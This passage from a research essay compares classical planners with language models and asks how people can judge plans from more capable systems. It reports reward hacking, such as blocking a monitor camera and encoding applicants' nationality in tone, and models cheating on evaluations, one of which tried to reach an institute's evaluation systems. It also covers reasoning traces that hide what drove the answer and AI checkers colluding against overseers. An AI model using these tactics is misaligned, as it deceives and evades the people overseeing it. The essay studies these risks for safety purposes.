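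A learned planner has no equivalent line. The delivery policy came from rewarding arrivals in London, and sending packages to Paris instead would mean training it again. A language model does take its goal from a prompt, but its response depends on dispositions, or tendencies, that it acquired in training. This often helps. A language model asked to fire a gun and then reload it is unlikely to count a gun that was loaded all along as success, and it may guess that the company wants its truck back. Training can also instil aims that the user does not share, and nobody can find those by reading a file. (Drexler argues that training on bounded tasks does not create lasting drives.)

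The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across an example while testing language models on hacking tasks. A model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system, within stated rules. One task had a configuration error that made it impossible. A classical planner with enough time would have finished its search and reported that no plan existed. The language model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, though it did no damage.

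AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. More capable models did not try more often, which the institute takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal. Training may have improved since then, as Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covered a report in December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

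### Plans that score well by looking good

Developers can reward a system for succeeding at the task, which a program checks, for instance by testing whether a simulated package arrives. They can also reward it for a rater's approval, in which case a person or another model reads the output and scores it. Language models usually get both kinds of reward.

Neither reward is quite what the developers want. A system trained on success learns whatever passes the test, while one trained on approval learns whatever raters like. A familiar result of training on approval is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. If raters tended to mark down delivery plans with long customs warnings, training would favour plans without the warnings, even on routes where customs officers often hold packages.

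Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show in *MONA* how both kinds of reward can fail together. They trained a language model to solve programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten test cases, which another language model scored for correctness. Then it wrote a program, which was scored on the share of those tests it passed. Neither score depended on whether the tests covered the whole problem.

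Suppose the problem is to decide whether a number is prime. A program that always answers "yes" will pass any set of correct tests that uses only prime numbers. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned tricks like this, such as writing tests that all had the same right answer. It scored high in training, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

A rater who looked at the test cases would find no mistakes in them, and the program does pass. The problem comes from combining the two. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps.

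### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Their remedy is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of later rewards

where later rewards may count for somewhat less than immediate ones. The second term is what teaches an agent to set things up in advance. MONA removes it and favours the action that maximises

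*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

In a toy experiment, an agent on a grid is supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when a block goes in. Each block in the hole adds 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. Suppose the intended plan takes 10 moves, so it scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The agent could instead push a block in front of the camera and then put both blocks in the hole. If that takes 30 moves, it scores 2 − 0.30 = 1.70.

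Ordinary reinforcement learning finds this trick because it credits the second point to the earlier move that blocked the camera. Under MONA, that move earns only −0.01 plus the overseer's approval. The researchers calculated the approval from how well an agent following the intended plan would do from each position. Blocking the camera does nothing for that plan, so the MONA agent did not learn to do it. Even when the researchers made the approval quite inaccurate by adding heavy noise, they could still get good performance without the trick by using a somewhat longer time horizon in training.

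MONA also worked on the programming problems. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program could influence how the model wrote its tests. The MONA models scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on the thorough tests.

In the third experiment, a language model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

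Ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than they could have without using nationality. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, an applicant's income barely exceeded their expenses. The rewritten text was favourable when the applicant was Welsh, but dwelt on the thin margin when the same applicant was English. Switching the nationalities and changing nothing else made these models do much worse. The MONA models did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the switch made no difference to them.

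An accident in one run suggests that the monitor did not cause the models' concealment. The researchers had reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged references to nationality, and the model still hid them. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The overseer's ignorance of results proved essential. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish each application and used the outcome in place of the overseer's approval. The model in training soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary.

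This restriction can keep an agent from learning good moves that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made a move that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it little approval, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought the risks were still limited. Their evidence comes from simple settings, namely two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and a small grid.

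MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Sycophancy is another single-step trick. MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step tricks that reinforcement learning creates, so a model might still pursue one because of dispositions it acquired elsewhere.

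A MONA agent still gains by making its current step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it. But an explanation gives the agent another way to win approval, and they say this can make single-step tricks more likely.

### Why a step is in a classical plan

Explanations of classical plans do not have this problem, since a program can work them out from the plan and the domain model. The basic unit is the causal link. It joins a step that makes a fact true to a later step that needs the fact, provided that no step in between deletes it. The start state counts as a supplier of facts, and the goal counts as a user of them. The delivery plan has these links:

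| Supplied by | Fact | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Truck in Paris | Loading, driving |
| Start | Package in Paris | Loading |
| Start | Route from Paris to London | Driving |
| Loading | Package on truck | Unloading |
| Driving | Truck in London | Unloading |
| Unloading | Package in London | Goal |

The table shows that the truck has to be loaded because unloading requires the package to be on the truck, and the goal requires unloading. It also shows that loading must come before driving, because driving deletes "truck in Paris", which loading requires. The user could remove any step that supplied nothing to the goal or to another step.

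These links justify the plan only to someone who accepts the model behind it. Suppose the planner sends the truck to London through Brussels. Causal links support every step, but a user who believes there is a direct road from Paris will still wonder why the truck isn't taking it. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation given only in the planner's own terms a "soliloquy" and argue that it is inadequate in most realistic situations, because people's models of a task differ significantly from the planner's. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), describes earlier explanations as closer to a debugging tool for experts.

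Chakraborti and colleagues propose model reconciliation instead. Let *M* be the planner's model and *H* the user's idea of it. The planner has a plan that is optimal in *M* but may not be optimal in *H*. An explanation is a set of changes to *H* after which the same plan is optimal there too. For the truck, it works like this:

1. In the user's model, the best plan has three steps: load, drive to London and unload. The planner's version has four, so it looks wasteful.
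2. The program compares the two models. It finds, say, that the planner's model has no direct road and also allows trucks to carry more packages than the user thinks.
3. It looks for the fewest changes that make the four-step plan optimal for the user. Removing the direct road is enough, so the explanation is "there is no direct road from Paris to London". The program leaves out the trucks' capacity.

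Even ten differences between the models give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of changes to consider. There may also be more than one smallest explanation. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

The planner's model, rather than the user's, might be wrong. If the direct road reopened yesterday, the explanation shows the user which fact to correct. A causal link for the drive through Brussels would not have included that fact.

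Model reconciliation requires someone to give the program a model of the user. The program then searches for what to tell the user to make the plan look right. This is safe as long as everything it tells the user comes from the planner's own model. If the program could also choose false statements, the same search would find the shortest lie that made the plan acceptable.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a different approach, in which users question a plan by adding constraints. Someone who asks "why go through Brussels?" is in effect telling the planner to avoid Brussels, and can then compare the new plan, if there is one, with the original. The program doesn't need a model of the user's beliefs, but the user has to know what to ask.

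### Whether a reasoning trace does the same job

Nobody can derive a reasoning trace from the plan and check it, even if the trace reads like an explanation of the plan. The same network produces both, and the trace may leave out whatever determined the answer. The experiments with rhyming couplets showed that a language model can also plan in its activations without writing the plan down.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined how faithful traces are, meaning how well they reflect what led to the answer, by adding hints about the answer to questions. Naru News, in *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), reports the main result: when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only one time in four on average. AISI found similar gaps in much newer models. When these models attempted to cheat, their traces often contained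 no reasoning about it. In other cases, a model considered in its trace whether an action would be cheating, and then took it anyway.

Traces can still be very useful for catching misbehaviour. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to end a test early so that it looked like a pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught this 60% of the time, compared with 95% for one that also read the traces. Any incriminating sentence in a trace helps a monitor, but a user who relies on a trace to justify a plan needs it to include every reason that mattered.

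Even the more modest use depends on how developers train the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the traces. Language about shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's safety report on the model, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the shortcuts increased by the same proportion, about four times as many went unmentioned at the end as at the beginning (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The report also found that mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty could not affect the traces, which points to the penalty as the cause. It was a small run,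 and Google did not use it for any released model.

The penalty meant that the trace was now scored too. As with the programming tests, the model learned to produce what scored well, and the trace became a worse guide to what the model was doing.

Such accidents do not always do this much damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the traces of several models, but it found no clear drop in how much the traces revealed. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. The damage probably depends on how much pressure training puts on the traces, and neither company would apply that pressure deliberately.

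A better reason to trust a trace is that the model may be unable to solve the problem without it. In that case, the trace has to contain much of what produced the answer, just as a person multiplying large numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate results. This argument weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models with lower perplexity in the first stage of training could solve more problems without a written reasoning trace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers work to reduce it at that stage. Some changes to a model's architecture also increased what it could solve without a trace. Developers cannot easily avoid this problem, because the same progress makes their models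 more capable in general.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well a model can control what appears in its trace when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and that further training after the first stage made them worse. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can make models better at it. They call both measurements imperfect stand-ins for how informative a trace is, but they expect traces to become less informative as models improve.

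AISI's tests provide similar evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including the tendency to write reasoning down. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

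Training might also make traces more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces they or others had made less revealing, for example by training against a monitor, and all three improved. However, a trace can predict an answer well without giving the real reason for it, so this training helps a monitor more than it helps someone who wants a justification.

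A program can compute the causal links in a PDDL plan, even if a language model wrote it, so the user can find out what each step is for without the trace. The links don't show why the planner preferred this plan to others that also reach the goal, such as a route to the factory that keeps oil away from the fountain. A classical planner's action costs and search code explain that choice, but for a language model, the trace may be the only written account, and it may omit the real reason.

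## Judging plans from a planner more capable than its user

A user who cannot rely on a planner's explanation has to judge the plan itself. People could do this with classical planners, even though the planners were far better at search. In the block-stacking tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used, the classical planner LAMA found plans of up to 1,194 steps, which hardly anyone could have worked out by hand. But LAMA's input files contained no information about the blocks' material. A person who knew that some blocks were glass could reject a plan that stacked heavy blocks on them, without understanding how LAMA had found it.

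The fourth condition, that the planner is far less capable than its user, depended on this difference in knowledge. Language models learn from text about glass, customs, employment law and many other subjects that their users may know little about. If they can also search as well as a classical planner, it isn't clear what advantage the user still has.

### Language models catch up with classical planners

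Until recently, the usual view was that language models could not plan. Studies from 2023 onwards found that GPT-4 and other models of the time failed at small, simple puzzles. The block-stacking tasks in PlanBench, a widely used test collection, had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) still reached a fairly negative conclusion. They gave 93 PDDL problems from five domains to nine language models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, and to Fast Downward, a classical planner that had ten minutes per problem. The two best models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that reasons before it answers, each solved 63.4%. The models did well at moving blocks and running an elevator, and badly at mixing drinks and tidying a house, where a robot has to keep track of what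 it is holding and what is in its way. Goebel and Zips also suspected that some of the successes came from memory, because the problems were from old competitions and may have been in the models' training data.

Corrêa and colleagues, who first published their comparison in November 2025 and updated it in 2026, dealt with part of that worry by generating new tasks, 45 for each of eight domains. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The totals given earlier (245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner) hide large differences between the domains:

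| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Running an elevator | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Fetching spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
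| Delivering packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from the sandwich and spanner domains, where the same few actions repeat many times. Scorpion Maidu solved 25 more tasks than Gemini across the other six domains. A user could also run several classical planners. Picking the best of the three tested for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, compared with 247 for picking the best language model for each. Rough parity seems a fairer summary than a win for either side, though Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

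The last column helps show whether Gemini relied on memory. Its reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, even with random strings in place of every name. For example, it might work out that a task about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. It never recognised the elevator, rovers, sandwiches or spanners domains. With the names scrambled, it solved seven fewer tasks in total across the four domains it recognised, and also seven fewer across the four it didn't. This suggests that its scrambled score did not depend mainly on recalling familiar puzzles, because the score should then have held up much better in the domains it recognised. Older models depended on the names far more. When the names were scrambled, GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none, and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93.

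The classical planners need far less computing power. They ran on one processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory and often finished in seconds, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory to run. Classical planners also have a clear advantage when the user wants the shortest possible plan, because a method that only generates a plan as text cannot guarantee that it is the shortest. GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps, but VAL's approval doesn't show whether a much shorter one exists.

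VAL would catch an invalid plan from any of these systems, but they lack the protection that classical planners gave their users. Classical planners were strong at search but knew nothing beyond the file.

### How far agents have come on real work

PDDL tasks leave out most of what makes real work hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) concerns tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from more capable agents.

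Success rates also varied widely by task. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers January to July, reports that more than half of the successful longer tasks needed at least one human intervention.

On these figures, agents are still less reliable than the OpenAI researchers who use them, but those researchers are unusually able users. A shopkeeper who asks the same agent for a stock-control program is already far less capable than the agent at designing databases, and can't be expected to notice a bad design. Whether the fourth condition holds therefore depends as much on the user as on the model.

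*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed still found fault with the agents' judgment. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but that a coding agent helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. Users need this kind of judgment to recognize when a valid plan is a bad idea, so the gap between people's judgment and the agents' is more important to track than the agents' success rates.

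### The tool AI debate

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, argued over what it would be like to take advice from a planner more capable than its user. The institute, a research group, expected advanced AI to be catastrophic unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals.

Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute had overlooked an easier option. His argument, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. It scores several routes on distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. If he dislikes the result, he changes the settings or ignores it. Nothing in the program is trying to get him to take the route, so it has no reason to trick him.

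Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" by what each program does after calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. A programmer who can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out can always choose to display it instead. Karnofsky believed that this would work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as capable as people across all kinds of tasks. He sketched such a program, which would turn the user's request into a scoring function, predict the outcome of every possible action, and report the action with the highest score.

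Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that even Google Maps can't work like that, because there are too many routes to try. He would begin with A* search, which repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest value of

*g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost so far and *h* an estimate of the cost still to come. If *h* is never too high, the search finds a cheapest route. To go faster, a programmer can multiply *h* by a weight, such as 1.5. The result may then cost up to 1.5 times as much as the best route. If the best drive takes ten hours, the program may return any of the routes that take up to fifteen, and which one it returns depends on details of the search.

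When a route planner settles for a good route instead of the best one, it hardly matters which it picks, because all the good routes are harmless. A general planner would also have to settle for a good plan, and its choice would depend on which one its search could generate most easily. The user's approval of the scoring function would not extend to that choice.

The reply then lists four parts of Karnofsky's sketch that it calls "magical", a term for any component whose workings nobody has specified:

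- a part that understands what the user wants
- a model of the world that predicts what each action will lead to
- a planning method that finds a good action without trying them all
- a part that explains the result to the user

In classical planning, a person writes the goal and the domain model, a programmer writes the search, and another program can work out the causal links between the steps. These four parts are ordinary, and Google Maps is reassuring for much the same reasons. Comparing a more capable planner to Google Maps makes that planner seem reassuring too, even though all four parts would have to be quite different. Language models now do all four jobs to some degree, but they learned them in training, so the parts are still magical in Yudkowsky's sense.

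The fourth part causes the most trouble for a user who wants to judge a plan. If a chess computer such as Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences, with a score at the end of each. Or suppose a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. In 2012 nobody could confirm by inspection that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. Programs can now predict the shapes of many proteins, but they are learned systems too, and the user has to trust them instead of the planner.

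Yudkowsky argued that a demand for plans people can understand becomes one more thing for the planner to optimise. He adapted an example from a reader, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner outputs a forecast that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and dies, so the forecast was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. Scoring the plan on the patient's welfare instead of on accuracy would avoid this, but the planner might then give the patient false information that led to a good outcome.

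Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were each partly right. The same language model can serve as an adviser or an agent, depending on whether a program carries out what it writes, which supports Karnofsky's claim that execution is a separate step. But Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without waiting for a person to confirm. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because asking a person each time would be more trouble than it is worth. Coding agents have also moved toward acting without confirmation. Karnofsky's other claim, that a tool has no reason to deceive, fits Google Maps better than a system whose training rewarded it for winning people's approval.

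Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what a person's approval adds to a machine's suggestion. The same question arises in Drexler's design, where people choose among rival proposals.

### Can people check a plan that would decide everything?

Ten years later, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky took a much harder line. He wrote that no output of an AGI is at once pivotal, checkable by people, and safe to use after they check it. A "pivotal act" is an action that would permanently remove the danger from advanced AI, for example by preventing anyone from building a dangerous system.

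He argues, roughly, that if people already knew how to perform a pivotal act, they could do it without the AGI, so a plan for one must depend on something the AGI has worked out and people have not. He concludes that people can't trace the plan's effects using only their own knowledge, because those effects depend on a world that the planner understands better than they do. He compares this with showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out.

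The weak point is the step from "people could not have found this plan" to "people cannot check it". Finding is often much harder than checking. Yudkowsky's earlier reply to Karnofsky contains a good example, the Rubik's Cube. It took some thirty years of work, by his account, before anyone had a program that could solve every position in at most 20 moves. But a child can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube and looking at it. (Checking that no 19-move solution exists is another matter.)

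Users can also learn what they need to know to judge a plan. Someone in the thirteenth century could discover with a simple pump that air heats up when squeezed, and build on that to understand an air conditioner. A planner might supply the missing facts with its plan, along with experiments that test them. Learning this way takes time, and the user has to hope that the planner has not left out the facts that count against its plan.

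A solution to the cube is easy to check because everything a move can affect is in view, whereas most of a pivotal plan's effects are out of view. Nobody traces all the effects of an ordinary plan either, such as one for building a bridge, but engineers can rely on the effects being mostly local and slow, and on being able to stop. A plan that transforms the world's politics or industry has few such limits, almost by definition. So the claim seems too strong for capable planners in general, but fairly plausible for the plans it was written about.

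Review protects users less when a planner can predict which harmful plans will be approved, as a capable planner trying to get something past the user might. Suppose one plan in a hundred is harmful, and a reviewer rejects 90% of typical harmful plans and 5% of good ones. If the planner's harmful plans are typical, 10 of them get through out of 10,000 plans, along with 9,405 good ones, so only about one approved plan in 940 is harmful. If the planner can predict the reviewer and proposes only harmful plans that will look good, all 100 get through. Slightly more than one in a hundred approved plans is then harmful, which is worse than with no review, because the reviewer has rejected some of the good ones. The planner does not need to intend this, since training that rewards plans for pleasing a reviewer also favors harmful plans that look good.

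### Proofs from a system that outstrips its readers

People can rely on results they could not have found themselves, and mathematics provides the best example. The Rundown AI reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs.

A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, as Isabelle/HOL did for the proofs about plan validators described earlier. The check works the same way whether the proof came from a student or from a system that no mathematician can follow, and regardless of what the author wanted. The reader has to understand the statement being proved and trust the checker.

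Without that help, errors got through in the same release. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day and made further corrections later in the month. A checker stops at the first line that does not follow, whereas a person reading an ordinary proof has to notice one wrong sign among hundreds of correct ones.

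VAL checks plans against a problem's PDDL description, so someone who could never have produced GPT-5's 1,729-step elevator plan can still be certain that it obeys the rules of the domain and delivers every passenger.

A proof justifies trust only in the property it proves. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts lists, together with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this request, because an empty list is in order. The user should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A more capable planner is more likely to find such omissions, so the difference in capability still matters when the user writes the specification, even though it doesn't matter when the user checks the proof.

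A correct result can also be unsafe. A proof that a fast method breaks a widely used cipher could pass every check and do great damage the day it appeared. A proof checker can show that the theorem is true, but people still have to foresee what others will do with it. Proof checking therefore only partly refutes Yudkowsky's argument. People can now verify results they could never have reached, but he mainly doubted whether they could verify consequences.

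### How people review plans in ordinary language

Most plans that language models write have no formal specification, so VAL can't check them and a person has to. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. A language-model agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in planning, by correcting the plan, and in execution, by stepping in while the agent acted.

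User involvement often improved the results, because people repaired weak plans and corrected errors, but in some tasks it made the plans worse. It was also mentally tiring and left people less confident in their decisions. Most importantly for safety, it did not help them judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that a plausible plan can mislead people into trusting an agent that has made a mistake. Approval depends on knowing whether to rely on a plan, which turned out to be a separate skill from improving it.

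Users' preferences are also a poor guide to whether a plan is useful. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper about planning with coding agents, cites evidence that people do not reliably prefer the plans that help them carry out a task.

Experienced users also take shortcuts. The 2026 paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. It also cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A classical planner's plan is a faithful proxy as long as whatever carries it out follows the listed actions, but an agent that interprets each step as it goes may not do what its plan describes.

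*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what reviewers miss. In the study, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective in a way that the checks did not catch. The researchers recorded where people looked, what they clicked and typed, and how confident they felt.

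People readily identified the faulty code when an automated check had failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect but were still highly confident. Some ran only general tests that could not have exposed it, and others misread evidence of it. This is discouraging because human reviewers are supposed to catch the defects that automated checks miss.

The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Several had checked carefully at first and eased off after a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Easing off makes sense, because if nineteen plans in a row were fine, a close reading of the twentieth will probably be wasted. But it also means that people review plans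 less carefully as the planner gets better, so they are least careful when a very good planner produces a rare bad plan.

Reviewers also have limited time. In one study that *Waypoint* cites, checking took up 22.4% of a session, which would be about 107 minutes of an eight-hour day. According to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. At those rates, a researcher would have less than two and a half minutes to check each hour of agent work. The two figures come from different settings, so this is only an illustration, but even a reviewer more capable than the agents could not read everything in that time.

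### Using one AI system to judge another

If people lack the time or knowledge to find the faults in a plan, a second AI system might point them out. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when a language model supplied criticisms. In 2024, Khan and colleagues simulated a gap in knowledge by asking human judges questions about stories the judges could not read. Two copies of a language model that had the stories argued for opposite answers, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

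Debate made the judges much more accurate, probably in part because the marked quotations gave them evidence that neither debater could fake. A plan is harder to debate because its consequences lie in the future, so there is no text to quote. The judge may also lack both the facts and the ability to follow the argument. The experimenters could tell that debate was working because they knew the right answers, but someone using it to judge a plan beyond their own understanding would have no answers to check against.

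Yudkowsky rejects schemes of this kind for very capable systems. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines one AGI checking another's design for tiny machines. Their goals differ, but the designer can promise the checker a share of the gains for approving the design. If each can reliably predict what the other will do, both gain from the deal at the expense of the people who set them against each other. The experiments on summaries and stories don't test this scenario, and it requires systems that can verify each other's intentions, which is a strong assumption. A more immediate problem is that both systems may miss the same errors, particularly when they come from the same developer.

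Within those limits, criticism is most useful when a person can confirm it without judging the whole plan. In the ring-stacking tasks described earlier, the reviewing model's objection was that a ring cannot come out from under another one. Anyone can see that this is true, even someone who could not have written the plan or found the fault. An objection such as "this supplier will probably fail in the spring" may be just as correct, but the user has to take it on trust, as they already had to with the plan.

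## Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has proposed an arrangement in which AI systems routinely criticise one another's plans. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he contrasts this "open agency" with a single advanced AI agent that has a goal, makes its plan in private and carries it out, so people face a powerful system that may be deceiving them. In an open agency, several models write rival plans, other models criticise them, people choose one, and further systems each carry out part of it.

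Drexler also calls this a role architecture because it specifies jobs and the relations between them but not which system does each job, so one model could do several. He thinks an open agency suits long projects that need many skills, such as developing a drug or building a factory. For tasks that require quick decisions, such as playing a board game or driving a car, a single agent may be efficient and not very dangerous.

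### A factory from request to revision

Suppose a company wants a factory that can make 10,000 batteries a day, within three years and for $200 million. Under the roles that Drexler described in 2023 and restated in January 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, the project would go roughly like this:

1. The company gives its goal to several models as a prompt, which can include the budget, a rough sketch and an earlier factory as a precedent. Between them, the models write forty plans.
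2. Other models compare the plans and look for faults. One finds that a proposed site floods. Another finds that the local grid can't supply enough power for five years.
3. The company's managers choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems.
4. The plan becomes a set of tasks, such as surveying the ground, designing the ventilation and ordering the presses. Each goes to a specialised system with its own budget, deadline and limits on its authority.
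5. Separate systems monitor spending, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to the managers.
6. The survey finds soft ground, so the managers ask for new plans.

Finally, Drexler addresses the standard worry that an agent with a goal may resist attempts to change that goal. A planning model gets its goal from a prompt, so the managers can change the goal by writing another prompt. A sensible plan also includes ways to revise it.

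People already organise themselves this way, and Drexler counts that in the model's favour. A space programme can send spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody in it understands the whole programme. Justin Bullock, commenting on the 2023 post, compared the model to the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which trained specialists hold ranked posts with fixed responsibilities and keep written records. Bullock thought that research on how organisations get officials to serve their goals could help design the roles, though he granted that the analogy between officials and language models has limits.

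### The four conditions

The managers can read the plan, but they may not be able to read the model of the world behind it. This is deliberate, because Drexler holds that interpretability matters more for proposals than for the processes that produce them. He sees a strong case for letting the models that draft and test plans communicate in forms that people may not understand. If a model predicts customs delays at one port, the battery plan may name a different port and leave out the reason. The managers can reject a badly explained plan, but the evidence on reasoning traces suggests that a good explanation may not reflect how the model reached the plan.

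Tasks have budgets, deadlines and scopes, but no fixed list of actions. A budget limits how much a system can do but doesn't determine what it does. A system with $50,000 to obtain a building permit could spend the money on an architect or on a bribe. The company could forbid bribery, but it would have to think of each harmful action separately, whereas someone reading three delivery schemas could see at once that no plan would include any such action.

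Critics take the place of a sound plan checker such as VAL. They can raise useful objections, but like any language model that checks plans, they can't guarantee that a plan they approve is valid.

Drexler explicitly drops the fourth condition. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any role. *Framework* presents this as an advantage, arguing that smarter systems do every job better, including criticism and oversight.

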